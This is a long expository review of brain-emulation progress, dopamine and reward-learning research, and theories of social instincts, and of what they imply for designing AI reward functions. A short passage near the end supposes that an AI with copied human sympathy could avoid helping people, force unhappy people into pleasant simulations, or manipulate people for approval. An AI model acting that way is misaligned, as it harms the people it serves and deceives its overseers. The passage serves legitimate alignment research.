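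Researchers filled in the missing numbers to build BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. It connects detailed models of 136 neurons to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The researchers checked the cell models against recordings from five neurons and used those five to set the values for the other neurons. They then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recorded activity. The zigzag shows that this set of numbers works, but other sets might work equally well and could predict different effects from silencing a neuron.

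Another approach is to ignore the biology and train a network to predict the worm's neural activity from its past activity. Networks trained on recordings from 284 worms can predict up to about 20 seconds ahead. Their developers estimate that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons argues that the worm is unusually hard to record, responding to critics who often cite it as proof that brain emulation is hopeless. Its head can swing by nearly twice its own width in a second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. The best recordings capture only about half of its neurons. This is a fair reply to the claim that larger brains must be even harder to study, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing chemistry, which larger brains share.

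### Where wiring has predicted activity

The best results come from circuits whose function researchers already knew. One such circuit, in the brainstem of young zebrafish, holds the eyes in position after they move. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses there. In their model, each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights based on the number of synapses. Although the map came from one fish, the model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons would respond to eye position in recordings from 20 others.

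In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) did something similar for the part of a fruit fly's brain that detects motion. They built a network of 45,669 model neurons of 64 types and took its connections from the fly's connectome. The connectome didn't provide the resting level of each type of cell, how quickly it responds, or the strength of a connection between two types. Since cells of the same type recur across the visual field, the researchers assumed that they share these properties, which left 734 unknown numbers.

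They chose these numbers by training the network to work out from videos how things were moving, without any recordings of neural activity. The trained network's predictions agreed with measurements of real neurons from 26 earlier studies. For example, two families of model cells became sensitive to the direction of motion, like their counterparts in the fly.

This is strong evidence that the wiring restricts what the cells can be doing, but it doesn't leave only one possibility, since 50 versions trained from different starting values arrived at more than one solution. The method also depends on knowing the circuit's task. Everyone agrees this part of the fly's brain detects motion, but nobody can write down a comparable task for the circuits behind a person's values.

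Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated the fly's whole central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. They used "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, which add up their inputs, gradually lose charge, and fire when their charge reaches a threshold. Suppose a neuron loses half its charge at each step and fires at 10. If it receives 6 per step, its charge rises to 6, then 9, then 10.5, and it fires. If it receives 4 per step, its charge rises to 4, 6, 7 and 7.5 but never exceeds 8, so it doesn't fire.

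The researchers set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, and used the chemical the first cell was predicted to release to determine whether it excited or suppressed the next. They adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse, which they assumed was the same everywhere. They didn't train the network on any task.

When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model correctly identified neurons that respond to taste and neurons needed to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons would trigger feeding movements when activated, and the researchers confirmed this by using light to activate such neurons in real flies. Stimulating the model's antennal touch neurons also activated the known circuit for grooming the antennae.

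These tests meet the standard that a mechanistic model should predict the effect of changing a part. As a control, the team also shuffled the connection strengths. *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* takes the simulation as evidence that anatomy alone constrains the fly's brain quite tightly.

But feeding and grooming are short, reflex-like responses. Schons points out that most of the virtual brain was silenced so it wouldn't interfere, and that the model can't learn, fly or court a mate. It also has no hunger, so it responds to sugar the same way every time.

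Researchers now have more wiring data. FlyWire, an online project whose members check and label neurons, has a map of a female fly's brain with 139,255 neurons. In September 2026, a consortium published the first map of a male fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. The male map has 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. Even with AI's help, reconstructing it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

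Comparing the two sexes showed that just under 5% of the neurons in the male brain are specific to males or differ from the female version. These neurons are concentrated in regions associated with decisions and the control of behaviour, while the neurons for sensing and movement are mostly the same in both sexes. This suggests where to look for the causes of behavioural differences between the sexes, but researchers would still have to switch the neurons on and off to show what they do.

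### Did a company upload a fly?

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video showing an animation of brain activity beside a virtual fly that walks towards a piece of banana, stops to groom itself and then eats. The company's chief executive announced the result on social media. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for a model that used little more than the wiring diagram.

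Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, describes a more modest system and doesn't mention the 91%. Andregg lists the ingredients of Shiu and colleagues' brain model, so the 91% may come from tests of that model, which had no body. Eon connected it to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the software activates the matching sensory neurons. It then runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds and reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 such neurons.

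One of these few signals means "go forward" and others mean "turn", but separate programs, already trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that in a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this work, and Eon didn't simulate them. The activity shown in the video came mostly from Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the visual system. Eon calls this activity "decorative" because it has little effect on what the virtual fly does.

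The omission of the nerve cord is serious. A map published in *Nature* in June 2026 traces how the fly's nervous system connects with the rest of its body. It suggests that local circuits, rather than a central command post, control much of the fly's behaviour (reported in The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*).

A short script with rules like "if dust, groom" could have produced much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that even random signals could look like fly behaviour after passing through such a body. Eon could test this by scrambling the brain model's connections, running the same body and measuring whether the behaviour gets worse, but its account reports no such comparison. The project is still useful engineering, because researchers need a body to test a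 brain model on longer behaviours. But the video is much weaker evidence about the fly's brain than Shiu and colleagues' experiments, which could have shown that the model was wrong about real flies.

### The mouse's digital twin

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fly. The largest piece of its brain mapped in detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. MICrONS, a consortium of laboratories, published the map in 2025. The piece contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses that software detected, though people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Before removing the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare what a cell does with what it connects to, which is rarely possible in a mammal.

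A companion paper, *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes a digital twin, a network trained to reproduce the recorded responses of a particular brain or brain area. The researchers first trained a shared core on recordings from several mice watching natural videos. They could then reuse the core to make a twin of a new mouse with only a little data from that animal. The twins accurately predicted responses to new natural videos and to kinds of images they had not been trained on, such as drifting dots and noise patterns.

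This is a much harder test than predicting more of the same videos. But the twin isn't a model of the circuit, because its developers didn't build it from the wiring. The shared core processes the video, and a separate output for each recorded neuron turns the result into a predicted response. Deleting one neuron's output therefore doesn't change the predictions for the others. In a mouse, silencing a neuron affects the cells it connects to, and the twin can't predict those effects.

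The twin did help Ding and colleagues (2025) study the circuit in another way. They used it to work out what each neuron responds to, and then checked the wiring map. Neurons that respond to similar visual features were more likely to be connected, even when they were in different layers or areas of the cortex. The researchers could not have made this finding without the map, but it doesn't explain what the connections do for the animal.

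Other groups build models of the mouse's cortex from its biology. The Allen Institute's *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) reports a supercomputer simulation of the cortex, intended for virtual experiments. Unlike the twin, such models have parts that a researcher can remove. But nobody has mapped most of the connections, so developers have to infer them from statistical rules. Researchers therefore still need to test a virtual experiment's predictions in mice.

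### The distance to a human brain

This table shows the gap between the data for a fly and the data for a person, using figures from Schons and from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Whole nervous system, about ten times | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | More than 70,000, about once a second |
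| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain of a female and a male | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, a millionth of the brain | Small samples in patients |

The human sample contains about 16,000 neurons, and people had fully checked 104 of them by 2025. Images of a whole human brain at the resolution needed to trace its wiring would fill more than two billion terabytes.

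The cost of mapping is falling quickly. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent projects in small animals cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, a human map would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would cut the total to $86 billion.

Estimates for the mouse have changed even faster. Wellcome's 2023 plan, *Scaling connectomics*, put the cost of checking a whole mouse brain by hand at $7 billion to $21 billion, plus up to $300 million for imaging, and expected the work to take up to 17 years. Three years later, Schons thought about five years and $100 million might be enough. A new AI program cuts the checking by a factor of about 80. Researchers can also swell brain tissue to 20 times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve the connections, and tag each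 neuron with its own combination of coloured proteins. The new figure is a projection, because nobody has yet combined these methods on a whole mouse brain.

Recording activity is harder than mapping because it requires a living brain. The best optical methods can sample about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements per second. Sampling every human neuron 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion, nearly a million times as many. Light doesn't penetrate far into tissue, and electrodes damage it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect whole-brain recordings of single neurons to remain extremely difficult in any mammal. They want researchers to study small animals to learn how to infer a neuron's activity from its connections and molecules, and then apply what they learn to larger brains, though no one has shown that this will work.

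Computing power is a smaller obstacle. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simple neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of normal speed. But they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth as many synapses as a real one has, so there was little reason to expect the network to think like a person.

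Schons estimates that accurate emulations of a fly or a young fish could arrive in three to eight years. A mouse emulation would follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. The costs could be ten times higher, and the human emulation could arrive 20 to 50 years later than that. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, gives similar dates, but it isn't an independent check because it draws on the same group of researchers.

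AI might shorten these times, as it already has for tracing neurons. Schons doubts it will speed up the whole process, because much of the work is handling tissue, which can't go faster than the chemistry allows. Schons first became interested in emulation as a way to make AI share human values, but is now less sure of that idea because AI is developing so fast. The first human emulation would also probably combine data from many people, making it a generic brain without any particular person's memories or character, and it's unclear whose values it would have.

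### What recordings from people can settle

Until then, researchers studying how people think have to rely mainly on coarse measurements. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes a few seconds after neural activity does. A typical scan divides the brain into small cubes. If human cortex has about 16,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, a cube two millimetres wide averages the activity of about 130,000 neurons. Two groups of neurons in the same cube can look the same on the scan even if they do opposite things.

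Scans can still help to choose between procedural models that predict different brain activity. One such model is that raters check the facts only when two answers sound equally confident. If a region that people use to recall facts were more active for these pairs than for pairs that differ in tone, that would fit the model but not confirm it, because the region may also respond to difficulty or hesitation. Equal activity for both kinds of pair would count against the model, provided the scan could have detected a difference.

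Electrodes implanted in the brain record individual neurons with millisecond accuracy. Surgeons place them in patients for medical reasons, so researchers usually can't choose the spot that would best test their theory. One array typically records up to about 1,000 neurons, which may be enough for a small area. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) compares a brain region, where many neurons do overlapping jobs, to a choir in which hearing 1% of the singers gives a good idea of the music.

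Researchers can know what a brain region represents without knowing how it works, though. For example, engineers can already operate an artificial arm using recordings from the areas that control movement. An AI program learns which patterns of activity go with which movements, so nobody has to understand the circuit. The same review calls the retina the best-understood neural circuit, because researchers can control the light that enters it and model much of how it processes that light. By contrast, they don't fully know what the inputs are for learning and memory.

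Researchers have switched chosen neurons on and off in flies, but such experiments are mostly impossible in people. They can stimulate the human brain through electrodes that patients already have, or with magnetic pulses through the skull, but both methods affect many cells at once. They can also change what a person sees or reads. In a 2023 study that Martin Schrimpf describes in Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand — and Control — the Brain*, researchers used a model to write sentences intended to raise or lower activity in readers' brains, and scans confirmed that the sentences had those effects.

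This is impressive evidence that the model predicts the response to new sentences, but it isn't an intervention on a part of the brain. Schrimpf accepts that researchers may not understand the internal mechanisms of such models, and says they are still far from influencing neural activity in this way for decision-making and general memory.

A project announced in November 2026 will take the same approach on a larger scale. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), scientists plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on them. They will use a powerful fMRI scanner and magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields and tracks activity much faster than fMRI but locates it less precisely. With about 140 hours per person, the data could show how one individual's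 brain responds across many tasks, which short studies can't do. Even if the model predicts those responses perfectly, it will be a model of signals averaged over many thousands of neurons. To find out which cells produce a preference, researchers would still need to change something in the brain and see whether the preference changes.

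## What is known about how the brain produces values and social motives?

Researchers have changed the activity of particular brain cells in animals and watched what the animals then learned to want. These experiments support a detailed account of how a brain learns what leads to reward. Researchers understand much less about what makes something rewarding in the first place, especially when the reward is another person's approval or happiness.

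### Learning from surprise

The main account uses the reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward expected before. In the usual model it is

d = r + gV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward at this moment, V(now) is the future reward the animal expected from its situation, V(next) is what it expects from the situation that follows, and g discounts later rewards. After each step, V(now) moves by d times the learning rate.

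Suppose a monkey sees a light, and a drop of juice worth 1 follows one step later. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the monkey expects almost nothing while it waits for the light. Let g be 0.9.

| Event | Calculation | d |
|---|---|---|
| Juice, before the monkey knows what the light means | 1 + 0 − 0 | 1 |
| Light, after learning | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 | 0.9 |
| Juice, after learning | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 |
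| No juice after the light | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 |

With a learning rate of 0.2, the value of the light rises to 0.2 after one pairing, 0.36 after two and 0.49 after three. It eventually gets close to 1, and the juice is no longer a surprise.

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) showed that dopamine neurons in the monkey's midbrain follow this pattern. The cells fired a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkey had learned that a signal predicted the juice, the cells fired at the signal instead of the juice. If the juice failed to come, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. Nothing happened in the outside world at that moment, so the drop must reflect an expectation.

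Steinberg and colleagues (2013) tested whether this activity causes learning. Once a rat has learned that one signal predicts sugar water, it normally learns little about a second signal added to the first, because it already expects the sugar water. When the researchers activated the rats' dopamine neurons as the sugar water arrived, the rats did learn about the second signal. The evidence from people is more limited but consistent with this result. Zaghloul and colleagues (2009) recorded brain cells in patients who played a card game during surgery for Parkinson's disease. Cells that were probably dopamine neurons responded differently to unexpected wins and losses.

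Dopamine neurons don't all make the same prediction, though. Dabney and colleagues (2020) examined recordings from mice that received unpredictable amounts of water, and found that some cells responded to a given amount as better than expected while others responded to it as worse. This happens if cells differ in how much they learn from better-than-expected rewards relative to worse-than-expected ones. Suppose a reward is either 0 or 10, with equal odds. A cell that learns equally from both settles at a prediction of 5. One that learns three times as much from better-than-expected rewards settles at 7.5, and one that learns three times as much from worse-than-expected rewards settles at 2.5. Together, such cells can represent the spread of possible rewards as well as their average.

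Masset and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine neurons in mice also differ in how steeply they discount future rewards. If one cell multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 for each step of delay and another multiplies it by 0.5, the average of the two is 70% of the full value after one step, 53% after two and 43% after three. The second step cuts the average by 24% and the third by only 19%. A mixture like this could help explain why people don't discount at a constant rate, which is one of the errors that most damage reward inference.

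### What does dopamine compute?

Jeong and colleagues (2022) challenged the view that dopamine signals a prediction error in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. In their theory, an animal that receives a reward looks back for whatever came before it more often than chance would predict, and dopamine signals which events are worth explaining in this way. In one experiment, mice received drops of sugar water at random times without any signal. Their dopamine response to the sugar grew over time, whereas a prediction error should have started high and perhaps shrunk as the mice came to expect sugar in that place.

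Qian and colleagues (2025) replied with an experiment in which a smell usually predicted water. When they gave the mice extra water between trials without warning, the mice's dopamine response to the smell and their licking both fell. When a different smell signaled the extra water, both fell much less. This is a problem for the looking-back theory, because the original smell precedes a smaller share of all rewards in both cases. The prediction error account can explain the fall. Unsignaled water makes waiting more valuable, so if V(now) rises from 0 to 0.4 before the smell, d at the smell drops from 0.9 to 0.5. But to explain both results, the model needs a suitable description of what the mouse knows while it waits.

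Burke and colleagues (2026), from the laboratory behind the original challenge, found that mice learned a signal from about a tenth as many pairings with reward when rewards came ten times further apart. A model with a fixed learning rate doesn't predict this. Its defenders can let the rate grow with the time between rewards, but must then explain why it would. Both sides agree that dopamine helps animals learn which events lead to reward, but they still disagree about the calculation involved.

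Neither side explains r. In the example, juice is assumed to be worth 1. Robinson and Berridge (2013) showed that the brain can change such a value instantly. They taught rats that a lever signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats turned away from the lever. They then used drugs to give the rats their first craving for salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it before tasting the salt again. A stored value based on past squirts would still have been negative. The rats must have combined what the lever predicted with what their bodies now needed, so any account of values has to include the system that sets those needs.

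### Byrnes's two subsystems

In *Two subsystems*, part of an online series revised in January 2026, Steven Byrnes proposes that the brain has a learning subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a steering subsystem, which does not. The learning subsystem is more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts out knowing almost nothing and builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes largely specify, and it supplies the reward function. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2026) argues that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from this function.

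This makes it hard to explain how an innate circuit can react to learned concepts. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who supports the theory, gives an example in Asterisk. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire feels ashamed. The bad feeling comes largely from the steering subsystem, but evolution can't have built in a circuit for "scientist" or "colleague", because people learn those concepts and different brains store them in different cells.

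Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains many small predictors, called thought assessors. Each one learns to predict a single innate reaction, such as a racing heart, from whatever the cortex is representing. Suppose a child sees a spider in the basement. A crude detector in the brainstem responds to the skittering movement, and the child's heart races. The predictor for a racing heart did not predict this, so it strengthens its connections from the cells that were active, including those for "spider" and "basement". When the child later visits the basement and there is no spider, the connection from "basement" weakens. The predictor corrects its errors much as V does in the juice example, but it predicts a bodily reaction instead of a reward.

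Once trained, the predictor can set off the reaction by itself, so the child's heart races when someone says there is a spider behind them. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) explains that a brain would need this because, if only a visible spider counted as bad, the child would learn to solve the problem by closing their eyes. The steering subsystem has to treat the thought of a spider as bad too, and the predictor makes this possible even though the steering subsystem has no concept of a spider. Similarly, a predictor trained on early experiences of disapproval could learn to respond to an admired colleague looking unimpressed.

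### Laughter as a test case

*A Theory of Laughter*, which Byrnes first posted in 2023, proposes a rule for one innate reaction. Human laughter may have evolved from the signals many animals use to show that a fight is only play, such as a dog's bow or a rat's ultrasonic chirps. Byrnes proposes that a person laughs when the steering subsystem has some evidence that the stakes are high and, at the same time, stronger evidence that they are low. When a friend tickles someone's neck, the touch is treated as a possible attack, but the friend is recognized as safe. People can't tickle themselves because their own movements don't startle them. In jokes, embarrassment or a broken taboo can supply the hint of danger.

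The original rule, preserved in the comments on the post, also required evidence of a social situation. Byrnes dropped this requirement after an autistic reader said it didn't match their experience. Another reader described a jaywalker who is narrowly missed by a car and feels surprise, then relief, but doesn't laugh. Byrnes answered that the body stays on edge for minutes afterwards, so the evidence of safety doesn't arrive in time. That may be true, but the theory becomes hard to refute if Byrnes can decide afterwards when someone felt safe. Byrnes accepts this complaint as fair.

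Finding the cells that would combine evidence of danger and safety would test the rule better than further examples. Marblestone writes that researchers have found these circuits in tickled rats, but Byrnes is more cautious. Researchers have located part of the midbrain involved in producing rats' laughter. That area is closer to the control of muscles than to the decision to laugh, and Byrnes could not identify the cells that would combine the evidence. One candidate group in the hypothalamus looked promising because rats laughed less than a tenth as often after researchers destroyed it, but other experiments link it to defence. Byrnes suggests tracing the connections backwards from the known midbrain area and recording from the cells that send signals to it. If none of them responded to danger and safety together, the rule would be in doubt.

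### How another person's feelings could become a reward

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, posted in 2024 and revised as a preprint in May 2026) proposes a mechanism for compassion that starts when someone notices another person, such as a friend called Zoe. A face or voice detector in the brainstem switches on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of another person". For a fraction of a second, this signal stops the cortex from attending to the body's own feelings, so any feeling the cortex represents at that moment comes from its model of Zoe. The predictors that learned from the observer's own pleasure and pain now indicate how Zoe seems to feel.

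The steering subsystem then adjusts this report. One setting records whether Zoe is a friend or an enemy, and the person's level of arousal reflects how much is at stake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Zoe's apparent pleasure is −3 and the stakes are 2. If she counts as a friend (+1), the reward is −3 × 2 × 1 = −6, and the person finds her suffering painful. If she counts as an enemy (−1), the reward is +6, and the person enjoys her suffering.

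The same circuit could also make people want to be liked. When Zoe makes eye contact with someone, that person's circuit fires strongly, and Zoe is probably thinking about them. If she feels pleasure, it is often because she enjoys their company, so they learn to seek that reaction from her. The circuit could thus produce four kinds of reward.

| | Zoe is thinking about something else | Zoe is thinking about you |
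|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: you want her to be happy | Approval: you want her to like you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: you want her to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

Because the proposed circuit can produce kindness, spite or indifference, it could fit almost any behaviour. To test it, researchers would have to measure the friend-or-enemy setting separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Byrnes is confident of the two subsystems and the predictors, but calls the specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". Rats will free a trapped companion only if they feel friendly towards it, which fits the theory. But as Byrnes points out, they might find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding without modelling its feelings.

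### Which parts does the animal evidence support?

Marblestone cites several findings in support of different parts of the theory. A 2023 study from Fei Chen's laboratory found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution put detailed instructions there and a general learning system in the cortex. However, these regions also control breathing, body temperature and hormones, which may need specialised cells whether or not those cells help train the cortex.

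Catherine Dulac's laboratory has identified cells in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive mice to seek company. David Anderson's laboratory has found others that control whether social contact leads to mating. These results are good evidence that some social motives depend on innate circuits outside the cortex, but they don't show how such a circuit could respond to a learned concept.

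Research on songbirds bears more directly on that question. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises until its own matches. When Gadagkar and colleagues (2016) distorted what zebra finches heard as they sang, dopamine neurons fired less after a distorted note, and more when a note that was often distorted was left unaltered. According to Marblestone, these error signals fade when the bird sings to a mate. So a brain can generate reward signals by comparing behaviour with something it has learned, and can switch the comparison off when the situation changes. Marblestone thinks the bird does this with something like a thought assessor. But Byrnes's assessors learn by predicting innate reactions, and it isn't obvious which innate reaction would teach a bird the song of one particular older bird.

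The fruit fly provides the most direct evidence for many separate teaching signals. It has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind signals to its own compartments of the mushroom body, a learning centre. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) compares the mushroom body to the vertebrate amygdala and ventral striatum, which also mark things as good or bad. The theory requires separate teaching signals like these, but we can learn little from them about human friendship.

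The most contested claim is that the cortex learns from scratch. Steven Pinker and many other evolutionary psychologists think evolution equipped it with specialised modules. Arcaro and colleagues (2017) found that monkeys raised without seeing faces didn't develop the patches of cortex that normally respond to them, which favours learning. In an earlier experiment by Sugita (2008), face-deprived monkeys still preferred looking at faces, which would fit an innate face detector in the brainstem. But Arcaro and colleagues' monkeys showed no such preference, so the evidence for the detector is mixed.

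Two experiments could count heavily against the theory. If an area of cortex responded to faces before an animal had any experience of them, and without help from the brainstem, the cortex would not be learning from scratch. The second experiment is a narrower test, of the compassion circuit. Silencing the "thinking of another" signal in a mouse should stop the mouse from reacting to a companion's distress but not to its own pain. This test can't be run yet because nobody has found the signal. Byrnes suggests looking for it among the cells that receive input from the brainstem's face detectors.

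Marblestone would also like to compare the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. Research on voles shows that such comparisons can mislead. Prairie voles form lasting pairs and some of their relatives don't, and the species differ in where their brains have receptors for the hormone oxytocin. Drugs that block the receptor had also interfered with pairing, so researchers widely believed the receptor was essential. But when Berendzen and colleagues (2023) bred prairie voles without a working receptor, the voles still formed pairs. Other mechanisms may have taken over as the animals grew up, but the result shows that researchers can misidentify the mechanism behind a difference between species even when drug experiments support their explanation.

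### Values learned from language and culture

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher with a background in neuroscience, accepts much of this picture of the brain but thinks Byrnes is studying the wrong part of it. He hypothesizes that the values people would want an AI to have are mainly concepts, such as "fairness", that people learn from others and store in a web of linguistic associations in the cortex.

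Innate rewards are strong when someone is starving, but people whose basic needs are met seldom feel them so intensely. When these people ask what they should do, most of the answer comes from what they have already learned from their culture. The cortex also sends signals back to the areas that evaluate rewards, so an idea learned from conversation can become rewarding in itself.

Good and bad feelings can spread between concepts that often occur together. If someone likes a party's school policy and constantly hears it mentioned alongside its trade policy, they may come to like the trade policy too, although neither implies the other. Millidge uses this to explain why people's values are often inconsistent, and why a conversation or a new social circle can change them.

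Byrnes objects that a learning system doesn't develop goals from nothing. If programmers set the reward in MuZero, a game-playing AI, to zero in every situation, it would act at random forever and never learn to pursue justice. This shows that something has to make some thoughts feel better than others, but not that it has to be specific. A general drive to win approval, combined with a culture that approves of fairness, might be enough to make people care about justice. Byrnes also gives approval a central role, so the two views are fairly close, but they differ over how much of a person's morality one could predict from the innate drives alone.

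Cases of brain damage show that the cortex matters for acquiring values, but they don't decide between Millidge's and Byrnes's accounts. Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. Both had grown up to behave badly towards other people with little sign of guilt, and they reasoned poorly about moral questions. People who suffer similar damage as adults can usually still say what is right, even when they don't act on it. Both accounts could explain these findings, because Millidge places important reward models in this part of the cortex and Byrnes suspects that some of the predictors for other people's feelings are there too. A better test would check whether people who share a culture but differ in one innate drive also differ in their moral judgments in the way that drive predicts.

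### Values as a direction of travel

Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, propose that good and bad feelings evolved from taxis, the ability of simple animals to steer towards food and away from harm. On this hypothesis, later animals came to steer in a similar way through the possible states of their own bodies, away from states like thirst or cold. Sennesh and Ramstead object to treating reward as an amount of stuff, such as juice, because no animal tries to collect as much juice as possible. Byrnes agrees that reward is a signal in the brain and not a substance.

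The test case is the worm *C. elegans*. Some of its sensory neurons respond to relative changes in a chemical's concentration, roughly the rate of change of its logarithm. A rise from 10 to 11 therefore produces about the same signal as a rise from 100 to 110. The signal is positive while the worm heads towards food and negative while it heads away, and neurons that monitor its internal state adjust how much each chemical matters. The worm is a convenient choice because it barely learns to predict rewards over time, so its movements show what attracts it now, whereas a mouse may be acting on what it expects later.

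A reward of this form is useful because an agent can't build it up by going round in circles. Moving from a concentration of 10 to one of 20 gives a total reward of 0.69, and moving back gives −0.69. This stops being true if the agent's needs change on the way, since a hungrier animal gets more reward from the same food.

Sennesh and Ramstead hope that knowing how feelings arise from the body will help identify what people want, which behaviour alone can't reveal. A fast heartbeat can mean attraction or exertion, depending on what the person believes is causing it. An AI that modelled both the bodily signal and the belief would have more evidence of what the person wants than one that modelled only the behaviour. It would still need normative assumptions about which feelings count, because people often value things that feel bad, such as training for a marathon. The proposed link between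 a worm following a smell and a person's sense of justice is still entirely hypothetical.

### What to put in an AI's reward function

A developer who used the prediction error formula to train an AI would copy a way of learning but would still have to choose r. The three accounts suggest different choices.

Byrnes argues that developers should work out the rules behind human social instincts and write something similar into the AI's reward function. Copying the human rules exactly could be dangerous. Sympathy makes a friend's suffering unpleasant. People can relieve that feeling by helping, but also by looking away or deciding that the friend is an enemy or doesn't matter. An AI with the same reward could learn the same ways to avoid helping. It might also force unhappy people into a pleasant simulation, since that would end the suffering it perceives. Byrnes thinks the desire for approval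 usually stops people from doing such things, but a powerful AI could win approval by manipulation. Developers would need to know how the drives balance one another as well as what each one does.

If Millidge is right, concepts matter more than innate drives, and a model that learns from human writing will acquire most of those concepts anyway. Developers would then have to make the AI care about its own concept of fairness rather than something that resembles it in training. They would also have to guard against feelings spreading between associated concepts, because anyone who controls what the AI reads could use this to gradually change what it values. Sennesh and Ramstead would have the AI model how people's feelings arise from their bodies and beliefs, and give it goals with the same structure. Their proposed first step is a simulated worm, and they have not specified a reward function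 for an AI that serves people.

Byrnes's approach matters most if future AI is brain-like, meaning that it learns continuously and uses its own model of the world to plan how to get reward. Byrnes expects this because language models get their abilities overwhelmingly by imitating human text, which Byrnes thinks will keep them from working things out far beyond what people already know. Language models have improved rapidly since Byrnes made this prediction, which makes it less likely to be right. Marblestone grants that if large language models turn out to be sufficient, we can learn little about AI safety from the theory. But the distinction between the two kinds of AI is not sharp, because companies already reward language models for completing tasks. The more of a model's behaviour comes from that training, the more it matters what the company chose to reward.

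## What has been tried with cognitive models and brain data in AI safety research?

Cognitive science has so far had little influence on how companies build their most advanced AI systems. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, calls this a missed opportunity. The evidence therefore comes mostly from small experiments, many of which measured something other than safety.

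### Measuring honesty against kindness

Suppose someone's friend has baked a terrible cake and asks how it tastes. "Terrible" is honest but hurtful, "good" is kind but false, and "not amazing" is somewhere in between. Yoon and colleagues published a cognitive model of this choice in 2020. It gives each possible answer a total:

(information weight × information) + (kindness weight × kindness) + (appearance weight × appearance)

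Information is the logarithm of the probability that the listener works out what the speaker really thinks. Kindness is the star rating the listener expects after hearing the answer. Appearance is how clearly the answer shows the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to be seen to have. As in Boltzmann rationality, speakers choose answers with higher totals more often.

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out appearance. The cake deserves one star. After "terrible", the listener thinks one star is 80% likely and expects 1.2 stars on average. After "not amazing", the figures are 30% and 2.3 stars, and after "good", 2% and 4 stars.

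| Information and kindness weights | "Terrible" | "Not amazing" | "Good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.06 | −0.50 | −2.33 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.60 | 2.42 |

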